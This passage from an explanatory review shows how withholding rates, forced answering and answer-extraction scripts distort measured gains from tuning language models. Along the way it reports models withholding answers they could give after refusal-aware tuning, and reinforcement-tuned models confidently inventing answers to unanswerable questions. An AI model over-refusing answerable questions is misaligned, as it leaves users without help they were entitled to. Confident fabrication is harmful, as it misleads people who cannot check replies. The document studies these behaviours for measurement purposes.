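When the prompt allowed withholding, the refusal-aware model withheld answers to questions without evidence, as its designers would want, but it also withheld answers to questions it could answer. Its accuracy on those answerable questions was more than ten points lower than its base model's under the same prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a brief answer and did not mention withholding, the refusal-aware model got 92.1% of them right, slightly more than the base model's 89.1%, so the drop came from withholding and not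 from a loss of ability to understand video.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Before tuning, it withheld an answer on 0.6% of questions with a visible answer. Refusal-aware tuning raised that rate to 10.7% and guess-aware tuning raised it to 7.1%, so even training that rewards sensible guesses can make a model withhold more of the answers it has.

In the study, every model that guessed at least 20 times was right more often in its definite answers than in its guesses hedged with "probably", by 16 to 44 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, was right in 92.3% of its definite answers and 65.5% of its guesses. Each gap compares replies from the same model, so it doesn't depend on differences between models. Many of the guesses were still right, and a model that withheld all of them would have left out a lot of useful information.

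The grader accepted any guess of the right kind that fitted the clue, which made the success rates higher than stricter grading would have. For the clip of the instrument, "a guitar" and "a ukulele" would both pass. After guess-aware tuning, the grader accepted 69.8% of the 8B model's guesses, the highest rate for any model in the comparison. The base model had guessed only 15 times, too few for a reliable rate, so it is unclear whether tuning improved the model's guesses or only got it to state guesses it could already have made.

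The same problem affects a test that uses another benchmark's questions. Zhang and colleagues asked the models 300 questions about what a person in a clip would do next, which the clip didn't show. The base model withheld an answer on 79.3% of them and got 9.7% right. The guess-aware model withheld an answer on 24.0% and got 25.7% right, even though it hadn't been trained on any of these questions.

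Tuning more than doubled the model's overall accuracy at predicting what people do, but the gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer rather than better predictions. The base model was right on about 47% of the questions it attempted, and the tuned model on about 34%. The tuned model attempted 55 percentage points more of the questions and gained 16 points in overall accuracy, so about 29% of its additional attempts were correct. Greater willingness would produce this pattern, since a model that starts answering harder questions will be right less often per attempt. It isn't proof, because the researchers never made the base model answer the questions it had declined. If it had got 29% of those right, greater willingness would explain the whole gain.

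Adding three worked examples to the base model's prompt, one for each kind of reply, produced a smaller version of the effect. The model's withholding rate on questions with partial clues fell from 50.3% to 34.5%, and suitable guesses rose from 1.4% to 9.3%. However, its withholding rate on questions without evidence also fell, from 86.7% to 79.1%. The examples made the model withhold less often, but they did not improve its score on a measure of how closely the type of reply followed the amount of evidence.

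### Information that doesn't reach the answer

So far, forced answers have served as the measure of what a model knows. But tuning can also change how well a model turns information into an answer (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*), which is a reason to be cautious about this measure.

Laubrock asked six open models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper article segments, and textbook chapter summaries. He compared each final model with its own pretrained model under an identical prompt, and determined each answer by comparing the probabilities of the German words for "human" and "AI". Because the format did not allow abstaining, the two measures from signal detection theory mean something different here than in the decision to answer. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well the answers separate AI texts from human ones, and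 the criterion (c) measures a lean toward one of the two words.

Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to find out what information the models contained. The probes separated human from AI texts well in every model, with a typical d′ of 1.35 for chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance, where d′ is zero. Some were below chance, because the model's preference for the answer "AI" was stronger for human texts than for AI texts.

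Tuning reduced sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the mean change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). Including two other wordings of the prompt brought the average to −0.29, but individual comparisons often depended on the wording, and only 8 of the 18 showed a decrease with all three. In models with published intermediate versions, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, for example, the sensitivity of Apertus 1.5 8B fell from +0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and then stayed near zero.

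A second task had the opposite result. Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, including the pretrained ones. Several pretrained models still answered poorly, and tuning corrected them. In a forced-choice test, this would look like a large gain in knowledge, even though the probes had detected the information before tuning and no model had been free to withhold an answer.

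Part of the poor performance before tuning may have come from the answer format. The pretrained versions of two Gemma models put only 18% and 25% of the probability on "True" and "False" combined. Pretrained models could also be very sensitive to the order of the options. OLMo 2 favored "AI" for 89% of the chat messages when the prompt named the two options in one order, and for none of them when the order was reversed.

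Tuning also changed how the models responded to information about the likely answer. Laubrock added a sentence to the prompt giving the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. When this figure changed, a perfect reasoner would adjust its odds on every text by a fixed amount. Pretrained models adjusted by less than this, and most tuned models by more. One sentence in the prompt can therefore make a pretrained model and a tuned model lean differently toward an answer, even if they judge the text itself equally well.

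The probes don't prove that the models "knew" who had written each text. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well, so the useful cues were on the surface of the text. A probe may also pick up patterns that the model itself never uses. The probe for newspaper segments ranked the chat messages the wrong way round, so it had not found a general sign of AI authorship.

Still, other evidence suggests that the models were partly failing to connect the cues to the right answer. When Laubrock put 16 labeled texts in the prompt, without any training, sensitivity on the chat messages rose reliably in 8 of 11 cases. In a separate experiment, he tuned the pretrained OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations and added 1,994 correctly labeled judgments of news texts. The added judgments improved its answers on newspaper segments and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages.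 The results from probes of how the model represented the texts changed little.

A gain on a forced-answer test may come from learning how to answer that kind of question, even when the base model left no question unanswered. To estimate that part of the gain, a tester could tune a second copy of the base model on the answer format alone.

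## How an answer format can distort the measured effect of tuning

A model's score can rise after tuning even if the model has learned nothing. The tuned model may answer questions that its base model left unanswered and get some of them right. The test gives unanswered questions zero points, so each of these right answers raises the score.

### Do tuned models answer more, and are the extra answers right?

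Withheld answers do score zero on most benchmarks, including nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined. The other two premises are claims about particular models, and either can be false.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models of the same size on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA. The last column of the table comes from *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same counts of withheld answers.

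| Instruction-tuned → reasoning model | Answers withheld, both tests | Accuracy, SimpleQA | Accuracy, FreshQA | Accuracy on questions both answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 1,136 → 102 | 6.0% → 5.7% | 38.3% → 32.2% | 12.5% → 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 2,492 → 76 | 5.3% → 7.3% | 35.2% → 36.3% | 17.4% → 17.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 480 → 81 | 21.4% → 29.7% | 52.4% → 53.5% | 27.5% → 34.6% |

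The argument fits the 32B models. The reasoning model withheld about 2,400 fewer answers, and its accuracy rose by two points on SimpleQA and one on FreshQA. Accuracy hardly changed on the questions that both models answered, so nearly all of the gain came from the newly answered questions. Those answers were mostly wrong, but there were so many that the correct ones still raised the score.

Greater willingness to answer explains the other two pairs less well. The 14B reasoning model gave about a thousand more answers but scored lower on both tests. DeepSeek R1 withheld answers less often than V3 and also scored seven points higher on the questions that both models answered, so willingness can't explain its whole gain.

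None of these pairs is a strict before-and-after comparison, because the reasoning models had different post-training from the instruction-tuned ones and R1 is not a direct continuation of V3. Zeng and colleagues did include two strict pairs, in which other developers had applied reinforcement learning to the 14B and 32B reasoning models. Withheld answers went from 102 to 103 in one pair and from 76 to 63 in the other, and SimpleQA accuracy fell by about half a point in both. Tu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning causes "attempt inflation", their term for turning withheld answers into confident ones. In these two families, the large drop in withheld answers had already happened before reinforcement learning began, so there were almost none left to reduce.

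### When both models answer everything

The main objection to this argument is that many models already answer nearly every question. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), all the reasoning models tested completed more than 97% of the questions. If the tuned and untuned models both answer everything, a difference in willingness to answer can't produce a gain.

Guessing can therefore inflate the measured effect of tuning only under one of three conditions:

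- The tester used different formats for the two models.
- The base model withheld answers even though the prompt told it to answer.
- Tuning improved the guesses themselves.

The base and tuned models can be tested in different formats when a developer takes the base model's score from an earlier publication or gives the tuned model more attempts at each question. Tu and colleagues describe reports that count a question as solved if the tuned model succeeds in any of many attempts, but give the base model only one attempt or a few. Each extra attempt is another chance to guess correctly, so the number of attempts is part of the format.

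A base model can also fail to give an answer when the prompt requires one. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) reports a pilot that asked Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. Lyu's software could find no stated answer in 45% of the replies. Most of the gain the software measured after reinforcement learning came from the tuned model stating an answer at all. Some of the missing answers may not have been withheld, since a reply can also go off topic or reach its length limit.

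If tuning improved the model's guesses, the gain doesn't come from a greater willingness to answer. Whether that gain counts as a distortion depends on what the tester wants to measure.

### One pair of models, three different gains

Suppose a tester takes the base model from the earlier 1,000-question example and its tuned version, and gives both the same questions under free and forced answering.

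| | Accuracy, free answering | Accuracy, forced answering |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63% | 75% |
| Tuned model | 74% | 76% |

Under free answering, where the model may decline to answer, tuning raised accuracy by 11 points, so the user gets 11 more right answers per 100 questions. But this measure doesn't distinguish wrong answers from withheld ones. The base model got 7% of the questions wrong and withheld an answer on 30%. If the tuned model withholds on only 5%, it gets 21% wrong, three times as many.

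When the model has to answer, the gain in correct answers is one point. This gain comes closest to measuring new knowledge, although better guesses or more skill with the format could also produce it. It is also small enough to be noise.

Comparing the base model's free score with the tuned model's forced score gives a gain of 13 points. This gain doesn't measure the effect of tuning, because forcing the base model to answer would have added 12 of those points without any tuning. Comparing the base model's forced score with the tuned model's free score would show a loss of one point.

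The four scores also explain the 11-point gain. Forcing adds 12 points to the base model's score and 2 to the tuned model's, which shows how many right answers each had been holding back:

gain under free answering = gain under forced answering + (right answers held back before tuning − right answers held back after tuning)

11 = 1 + (12 − 2)

Ten of the 11 points therefore come from a change in how often the model withholds an answer. The calculation assumes that forcing a model to answer only brings out answers it already had and doesn't change the others.

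### Right answers that the scoring misses

A right answer can also score zero because the scoring software doesn't find it. Lyu studied this in models tuned by reinforcement learning on mathematics. These models often learn to put the final answer in a box, a piece of mark-up that a program can easily locate. When asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," while the tuned model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a script that looked only for boxes gave the base model no credit.

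On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, this script showed a gain of 30.6 points after tuning. Lyu then scored the same saved replies with software that accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text, and the gain fell to 9.8 points. That was still too high, because the software missed some options that the base model had written out on a line of their own. A script from the Qwen2.5-Math project, which also picks up letters in the text, showed a gain of one point. A fourth script looked for a line beginning "Answer:", which the prompts hadn't requested, and showed a loss of 1.8 points.

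Lyu repeated the comparison with four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice tests. The average gain was 22.5 points with scripts copied from public code and 4.0 points with Lyu's own software, so 82% of the apparent improvement came from where the models wrote their answers. When language models read a sample of the replies instead, that share was 77%.

The effect was nearly absent in a 32-billion-parameter pair, at about 2%. The base model in that pair already put its answers in boxes when asked, and one pair isn't enough to tell whether the difference came from its size or its training. Lyu also generated all the replies with new prompts, so the 82% can't be used to correct published scores. But the base models had stated most of their answers, so a tester needs to separate replies the scorer couldn't read from replies that gave no answer.

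### A loss that became a gain

The answer format can also make tuning look harmful. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tuned open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. On 300 commonsense questions, the tuned models scored 3.0 points below their base, and the deficit appeared in all 12 versions tested. This looked like forgetting, a common side effect of tuning, but when the researchers asked the same questions again and requested only a letter, the tuned models scored 1.7 points above their base.

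The weights and questions were the same in both tests, so the first result can't show that the model had lost the knowledge. It is less clear that tuning improved commonsense. The two differences amount to about nine and five questions out of 300. The researchers also trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data. On a larger test, the three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. A deficit in 12 versions is stronger evidence than a deficit in one, but all 12 were tested on the same 300 questions. The safest conclusion is that the direction of the measured effect depended on the format.

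Asking for only a letter did not work for logic problems. The base model's score fell to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers, probably because these problems require several steps and the prompt left no room to write them down. Testers therefore have to check a format separately for each kind of question, since this one removed a distortion from the commonsense test but made the logic test useless.

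The normal prompt asked for reasoning followed by a final line with the answer. After tuning, the Alibaba model omitted that line from 24% of its replies to Greek questions. When the line was missing, the scoring software searched the rest of the reply for an answer, which was less reliable. The table compares this model's scores on all replies with its scores on replies that included the line.

| Subject | All replies, base → tuned | Replies with the final line, base → tuned |
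|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.9% → 83.3% | 96.0% → 95.8% |
| Commonsense | 82.4% → 75.8% | 82.8% → 78.8% |
| Logic | 42.6% → 37.3% | 42.7% → 39.5% |

In mathematics, the loss almost disappears among replies that include the line. This comparison has the same weakness as accuracy on answered questions, because a model may omit the line mainly on questions it is likely to get wrong. Format probably explains much of the loss in mathematics, but the right-hand column can't show exactly how much.

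The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving correct answers, writing the requested final line and finishing within the length limit. The share of replies without the line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, and accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2%. A control model that received random rewards stayed close to the starting point, with 22.1% of replies missing the line and 74.0% accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos claim only the improvement in format, because the 3.5-point gain in accuracy is smaller than the difference they had seen between random seeds.

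An earlier version of their scoring software had caused a much larger error. It took the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer, so a model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong could lose the point. In one test, this created a false advantage of 29.8 points for the tuned model, whose replies were shorter.

### Training a base model on the format alone

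A tester can estimate how much the format contributes to the measured effect by giving the base model a little practice with the format before the comparison. Erkan describes a way to do this in *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, a blog post for the AI company Aleph Alpha. The post describes the company's own research, which Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) report in a paper of the same title covering seven models and seven datasets.

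A soft prompt is a short series of vectors placed before the question, where written instructions would normally go. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model's weights. Aleph Alpha trained ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples from the benchmark's training questions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the vectors add about 0.0006% to the parameter count, and training takes about a minute and a half. This should be enough training to teach the answer format but too little to teach the subject being tested.

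In one example from the post, a pretrained model correctly works out that the answer to a word problem about seashells is 16, but it doesn't put the number after the required marker or stop there. Instead, it repeats the question and writes a wrong answer, 8. With a trained soft prompt, the model gives 16 in the required format and stops.

The researchers measured knowledge and format separately. For multiple-choice questions, they read the answer from the model's probabilities. For open questions, another language model checked whether the right answer appeared anywhere in the reply. Erkan reports that accuracy by these measures stayed flat during training, while the share of replies in the right format rose to between 90% and 100%. Soft prompts also brought the base models' benchmark scores closer to those of their post-trained versions than written examples did.

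These results support the claim that pretrained models can have answers that ordinary scoring misses. But the knowledge measure for open questions is lenient, since a reply that contains 16 and later 8 can pass. The method also doesn't separate failure to follow the answer format from failure to give an answer at all. If all the training examples contain answers, the soft prompt may teach a model to answer more often as well as where to put its answer. That would help in a comparison under forced answering, but it wouldn't show which kind of failure had lowered the original score.

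Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepared models without a set of training questions. They first used reinforcement learning on a single example to teach the format, then rewarded each model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to the test questions. Most of the advantage of fine-tuned models over their base models disappeared after this preparation. The treatment is stronger than a soft prompt because it changes the weights. Rewarding majority answers can also make a model better at choosing among answers it already gives, so the lost advantage may have included some of that skill as well as knowledge of the format.

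### What forced answering hides

Forced answering would make some useful tuning look worthless, so a tester can't always use it and ignore withholding. Suppose a developer tunes the base model from the two-by-two example to make better decisions about when to withhold.

| | Right, free answering | Wrong, free answering | Withheld, free answering | Accuracy, forced answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
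| Before tuning | 63% | 7% | 30% | 75% |
| After tuning | 70% | 5% | 25% | 75% |

The tuned model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is better for almost any user. Under forced answering, the effect is zero, because the model has the same candidate answers as before tuning and must answer every question.

Real tuning can change whether a model withholds an answer, and such a test would miss this change. The models that Wu and colleagues trained on expressions of self-belief hardly differed in accuracy until the researchers added "I don't know" as an option. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied mathematics problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could cut models' rate of declining to answer these problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training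 data, the models largely regained the ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. Models trained with and without unanswerable problems would therefore score nearly the same on a test containing only solvable ones, although those trained without them would confidently invent answers to questions that have none.

### Which gains are genuine?

People who measure capability want to know what a model can do when it attempts an answer, so they count right answers that come from partial knowledge. A model that can narrow four options to two has useful information, and a score that ignores its guesses doesn't measure that information. Wrong guesses also do little harm when a user can check them, as a programmer can by running a test on the model's code.

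People who measure knowledge or reliability object that a right guess doesn't show that the model knew the answer. A user who can't check a reply may be worse off with a confident error than with "I don't know". Zeng and colleagues interpret the fall in withheld answers among small reasoning models as a sign that the models are less aware of the limits of their knowledge. Tu and colleagues want developers to report, alongside every gain, how often the model withholds an answer and how accurate its stated confidence is.

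Neither group should measure improvement by the 11-point gain in the two-by-two example. If guesses count, they have to count for the base model too, which requires forced answering. The gain is then one point. If errors matter, a tester might subtract a point for each one under free answering. The base model then scores 63 − 7 = 56 and the tuned model 74 − 21 = 53, a loss of three points. The 11-point gain is a real change in how often the model answers correctly, but it isn't evidence of 11 points of new knowledge.

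Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) name this distinction in *Reachability Is Not Realization*. A model realizes a correct answer if it gives that answer under the normal procedure. The answer is reachable if a specified search finds it within a set limit, such as a fixed number of attempts. If forced answering serves as the search in the two-by-two example, tuning raised realized answers by 11 points and reachable answers by one point. Li and colleagues recommend reporting both before claiming that training has expanded what a model can do.

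Studies of reinforcement learning disagree in the same way. Tu and colleagues describe studies in which base models closed much of the gap with tuned models once they had as many attempts. This suggests that training mainly made the models better at selecting solutions they could already produce. Other studies found that, after long training, models reached solutions that the base model had not reached in repeated attempts.

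Repeated attempts are a more useful test for open problems than for multiple choice. With four options, a model that guesses at random on each of ten attempts has a 94% chance of choosing the right one at least once, so nearly every correct answer would count as reachable even for a model that knew nothing.

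## Withholding rates as a control within one format

Comparing free and forced scores means testing each model twice. A tester who has used only one format can still work out how much of a gain could have come from questions on which the base model withheld an answer and the tuned model gave one. These questions can add no more to the score than the base model's withholding rate in that format. If the tester has recorded each model's reply to each question, they can count these questions instead of relying on the upper bound.

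### The procedure

1. Test both models with the same prompt, options, token limit, answer extraction and scoring rule.
2. Grade each reply as right, wrong or withheld, and count unreadable replies separately.
3. Compare the two withholding rates.
4. Divide the gain into a part from questions the base model had answered and a part from newly answered questions.

Some published studies take the first three steps. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested whether a majority vote over many replies improves small models' answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Bahuguna used one prompt template and confirmed that it was identical in every run by comparing checksums, which are short codes computed from the text.

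A checksum doesn't help when a tester deliberately gives the models different prompts. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) put the same survey questions to people and to language models. Every model's prompt told it to respond with the number of an option, but the pretrained models' prompt also ended with "My response number is", so that those models only had to continue the sentence. The pretrained models still gave far more invalid responses than the instruction-tuned ones. If a base model needs this kind of help, the tuned model should get the same prompt. Running both models on both prompts would show how much the wording matters.

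The list of options has to match too. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the right answers to some questions and measured how often models answered anyway. The rates ranged from 17% to 100%. When the options included "none", every model did this less often, and the range fell to between 10% and 56%. But ten of the eleven models also became more likely to withhold an answer when the right one was still available. A withholding rate from a test with a "none" option therefore doesn't show what the rate would be without one, and the paper concludes that anyone who reports a rate should also report the format.

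### An upper bound on newly answered questions

The base model gets no credit for questions it withholds, so answering them could raise its accuracy by at most its withholding rate. If the tuned model's accuracy exceeds the base model's by more than that rate, the tuned model must have done better on questions the base model had answered.

In symbols, let a₀ and h₀ be the base model's accuracy and withholding rate, and a₁ the tuned model's accuracy. Let n be the share of all questions that are newly answered and right. Then:

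- a₁ − a₀ = n + (points gained on questions the base model had answered)
- n ≤ h₀
- points gained on questions the base model had answered ≥ a₁ − a₀ − h₀

For example, a base model might get 60% of the questions right and withhold on 8%, then get 72% right and withhold on none after tuning. Newly answered questions can account for at most 8 points of the 12-point gain, so at least 4 points need another explanation, such as new knowledge, better guesses or more skill with the format. This calculation needs only the two accuracy scores and the base model's withholding rate, and it follows from the definition of accuracy rather than from any published protocol.

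The bound assumes that the tuned model got every newly answered question right, which is unlikely if it was guessing. Blind guessing among k options adds only about h₀/k. The table shows how the split changes with the success rate.

| Share of newly answered questions that were right | Points from newly answered questions | Points left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the bound) | 8 | 4 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 7.2 |
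| 25% (blind guesses among four options) | 2 | 10 |
| 0% | 0 | 12 |

Blind guessing isn't a safe assumption either, because models often withhold answers that would have been right. In Kumaran and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's forced answers imply a success rate of roughly 60%, the figure in the table, on questions it had declined to answer. Ling and colleagues also found that models chose "Unknown", when it was offered, on many true/false problems they had answered correctly without that option. A tester who has only the published percentages should therefore report the bound and treat the blind-guessing figure as a point of reference.

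The base model's withholding rate limits how much of an accuracy gain can come from newly answered questions, but this bound is informative only when the rate is smaller than the gain. In the video experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model withheld an answer on 79% of the prediction questions and tuning raised accuracy by 16 points, so newly answered questions could have accounted for the whole gain.

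*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares the open model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off, using competition mathematics problems from AIME and AMC. Both modes use the same weights, so this isn't a test of tuning, but the same arithmetic applies if the model without reasoning takes the place of the base model.

| Test | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | No usable answer, reasoning off | Minimum gain on questions already answered |
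|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 19.4% | 72.2% | 6.0% | 46.8 points |
| AMC | 64.3% | 89.6% | 3.3% | 22.0 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.1% | 62.8% | 1.3% | 11.4 points |

On all three tests, nearly all of the improvement came from questions that the model was already answering without reasoning.

### Counting newly answered questions

A tester who has kept every reply doesn't need the bound. The table below gives one set of records that fits the example, on a test of 1,000 questions.

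| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Base model wrong | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| Base model withheld | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

The tuned model got 30 of the 80 newly answered questions right, which accounts for 3 of the 12 points. The other 9 points came from questions the base model had answered, where tuning corrected 120 errors and introduced 30. If the tuned model had also withheld some answers, the table would need a third column, and each withheld answer that the base model had gotten right would count as a loss.

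*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) uses a table of this kind for a different purpose. It sorts questions by a model's type of response before and after training it to admit what it doesn't know. The table is used to calculate how often the trained model refuses questions it should have been able to answer before training ("over-conservativeness") and how well it declines questions it can't answer ("prudence"). An overall honesty score averages prudence with one minus over-conservativeness. None of these scores measures how much of a gain in accuracy came from newly answered questions, but the table contains the counts needed to calculate it.

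Some of the movement between cells may be noise. If the tester samples replies at random, the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and withhold an answer in the next. Running the base model twice and comparing the two runs in the same table shows how much movement to expect without tuning.

When a tester draws several replies per question, the base model may withhold an answer in only some of them. The question's contribution to the newly answered part is then the base model's withholding rate multiplied by the tuned model's accuracy on that question. If the base model withholds an answer in 6 of its 8 replies and the tuned model gets 4 of 8 right, the question contributes 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 of a right answer. Averaging these products over all questions gives n, which still can't exceed the average withholding rate.

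### Putting an interval on the split

The figures of 3 points and 9 points are exact counts for the 1,000 questions in the example. A tester who wants to generalize to similar questions needs an interval, because a different 1,000 questions would have given different counts.

The usual method is a bootstrap. The tester draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the split. After several thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep the two models' replies to a question together, since both tend to do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. For the example, a standard formula gives nearly the same intervals as a bootstrap would:

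| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whole gain | 12 points | 9.5 to 14.5 |
| From newly answered questions | 3 points | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| From questions the base model had answered | 9 points | 6.7 to 11.3 |
| Minimum from questions the base model had answered, using the bound | 4 points | 1.2 to 6.8 |

The last row shows how much the bound is lowered by assuming the worst about the newly answered questions. A reader who has only the published percentages, and not the individual replies, has to treat the two models' results as independent. This widens the interval for the minimum to roughly 0 to 8 points, so the 4 points could be due to chance.

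On a small test, it is hard to tell whether a model's guesses were blind or drew on some knowledge. In the example, the tuned model got 30 of the 80 newly answered questions right, or 37.5%. The 95% interval runs from about 28% to 48%, so its lower end is just above the 25% expected from blind guessing. On a test of 100 questions with the same rates, the model would have got 3 of 8 newly answered questions right, and the interval would run from 14% to 69%, which is consistent with both blind guessing and substantial knowledge.

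Replies to the same question aren't independent, so a bootstrap has to resample whole questions, even when each has many replies. Bahuguna's corrections to his own paper include an example in which one model gave an answer in 99.50% of 12,672 replies, 64 for each of the 198 questions. An earlier version of the paper treated every reply as a separate observation and gave an interval of 99.36% to 99.61%. Resampling by question gives 98.97% to 99.84%, more than three times as wide.

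None of these intervals covers variation between training runs, so a claim about a training method needs several tuned models, with the split calculated for each.

### Requiring similar answer rates

Bahuguna adopted the simpler rule of comparing two models or conditions only if they answer at similar rates, and of publishing the answer rate next to every accuracy. The answer rate is the share of replies that contain a readable answer. If one model answers nearly every question and another answers two thirds, they have answered different sets of questions, and one set may be easier.

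Bahuguna needed the rule because reasoning models often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. MiniMax-M2.7 gave an answer in only 64.6% of its replies even with a limit of 16,384 tokens, compared with 99.5% for the small Qwen model at 2,048. Most of the missing answers were unfinished replies rather than replies like "I don't know", but both leave gaps in the data.

The rule led Bahuguna to discard his planned replication on a second model. In a trial of 32 replies with a limit of 6,144 tokens, the model answered every time. In the full run, 29% of the replies hit the limit and 89.3% contained an answer. The trial had used the eight questions with the lowest identification numbers, and the other questions needed replies about 1.7 times as long. Scoring only the replies that contained answers would have favored questions the model could finish quickly. Bahuguna estimated that reaching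 the planned answer rate would take a limit of about 41,000 tokens, which the remaining budget couldn't cover.

Althoubi borrowed the rule and, before checking the data, set a precise tolerance of two percentage points. All ten comparisons between reasoning on and reasoning off fell within it. The largest gap was 1.94 points, for the 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, where reasoning made the model slightly less likely to finish. Althoubi also writes that no model's answer rate on any test fell below 92.87%, but the paper's table includes a rate of 90.97%. This error doesn't affect the ten comparisons.

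A fixed tolerance suits large effects better than small ones. Two points hardly matter beside Althoubi's 53-point difference on AIME, but they could account for all of a one-point gain on a knowledge test. Testers should choose the tolerance based on the gain they expect.

Equal answer rates also don't guarantee that the models answered the same questions. Suppose a base model and a tuned model each withhold on 20 of 100 questions, with no overlap. The tuned model could still have gained up to 20 points by answering the questions the base model withheld on. It has also lost any right answers the base model gave to the 20 questions the tuned model withheld on. Measuring the actual gain requires checking the individual replies. Similar answer rates are therefore most useful as a control when both models answer nearly every question.

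Testers can often make two models' answer rates similar by changing the format for both, for instance by raising the token limit or telling both never to withhold an answer. Kalai and colleagues did this for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini by telling both to guess. Changing the format before collecting replies is better than deleting unanswered questions afterward, because deletion keeps only the questions that the more hesitant model chose to answer.

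### Comparing equal numbers of answers

If one model withholds more answers than the other and the tester can't change that, the tester can instead compare the models at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. This is standard in research on selective classification, which studies systems that may decline to classify a case.

In the 1,000-question example, the base model answered 920 questions and got 600 right, or 65%. The tuned model answered all 1,000, so the tester sets aside its 80 least confident answers to remove any benefit from answering more questions. If 20 of those 80 were right, the tuned model has 700 right answers among the remaining 920, or 76%.

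The two sets of 920 questions may differ, since each model in effect drops the questions on which its confidence is lowest. A tuned model can therefore score better because its confidence has become a more reliable guide to whether its answers are right, even if tuning added no new facts. Comparing accuracy on the questions that both models answered avoids this, and in the example it gives 600 and 690 right answers out of 920. But it leaves out the questions the base model didn't answer, so it may miss facts that tuning added there.

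An equal-coverage comparison also depends on how the tester measures confidence. Moon made such comparisons within single models, setting the answers each model chose to withhold against the same number of its lowest-confidence answers. When Moon measured confidence by the models' later judgment of whether each answer was true, the twelve models' actual choices withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 withheld than the lowest-confidence rule would have (95% interval 1 to 12). When Moon instead used the models' predictions, made before answering, of whether they knew the answer, the actual choices withheld about 6 fewer right answers per 100 than the rule, although the interval for that difference included zero. A tester who compares a base model with a tuned one at equal coverage should repeat the calculation with more than one measure of confidence.

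### Extra tuning runs as controls

All of these methods compare the tuned model with the base model. But any tuning can change reply length, style and willingness to answer, whatever the training examples teach. To measure these side effects, a tester can tune a second copy of the base model on data unrelated to the test, with the same kind of prompt, number of examples and settings.

Wu and colleagues gave their belief questionnaire to control models tuned only on emotionally neutral replies. This tuning alone made three models choose the "worthy" replies 14 to 24 points more often, so a comparison with the untrained models would have made the effect of training on the "worthy" belief look much larger than it was. Wu and colleagues don't report this control for the "I don't know" test.

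The bound also works with the neutral copy as the reference. Suppose the neutral copy in the earlier example scores 62% and withholds on 3% of questions. The tuned model gains 10 points over it, and newly answered questions can account for at most 3 of them. At least 7 points then need another explanation, compared with 4 when the untuned model was the reference. The comparison is fair only if the neutral data closely resemble the real training data. If the real data contain only confident answers and the neutral data include many expressions of doubt, the two copies will withhold answers at different rates for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

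Another extra run teaches the model the answer format before the test. In *Fine-Tune on the Format*, Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) studied models partway through training, many of which could pick out the text of the right option but couldn't produce its letter. Tuning the models first on a separate set of multiple-choice questions improved multiple-choice performance on all but one of the test sets. The researchers argue that this separates a model's knowledge from its developing ability to follow format instructions.

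To adapt the method to a before-and-after comparison, a tester would give the base and tuned models the same extra training. Any remaining gap between them would be less likely to come from differences in skill at answering with letters. If every practice question has an answer, the training may also remove most withholding and make the final test close to forced answering. The method would then be a useful check on a free-answering result but a poor way to study withholding. The extra training could also undo part of the tuning under study, particularly if it changes all the weights. A small adapter or a soft prompt, as in the Aleph Alpha work that Erkan describes, changes less.

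### Replies in the wrong category

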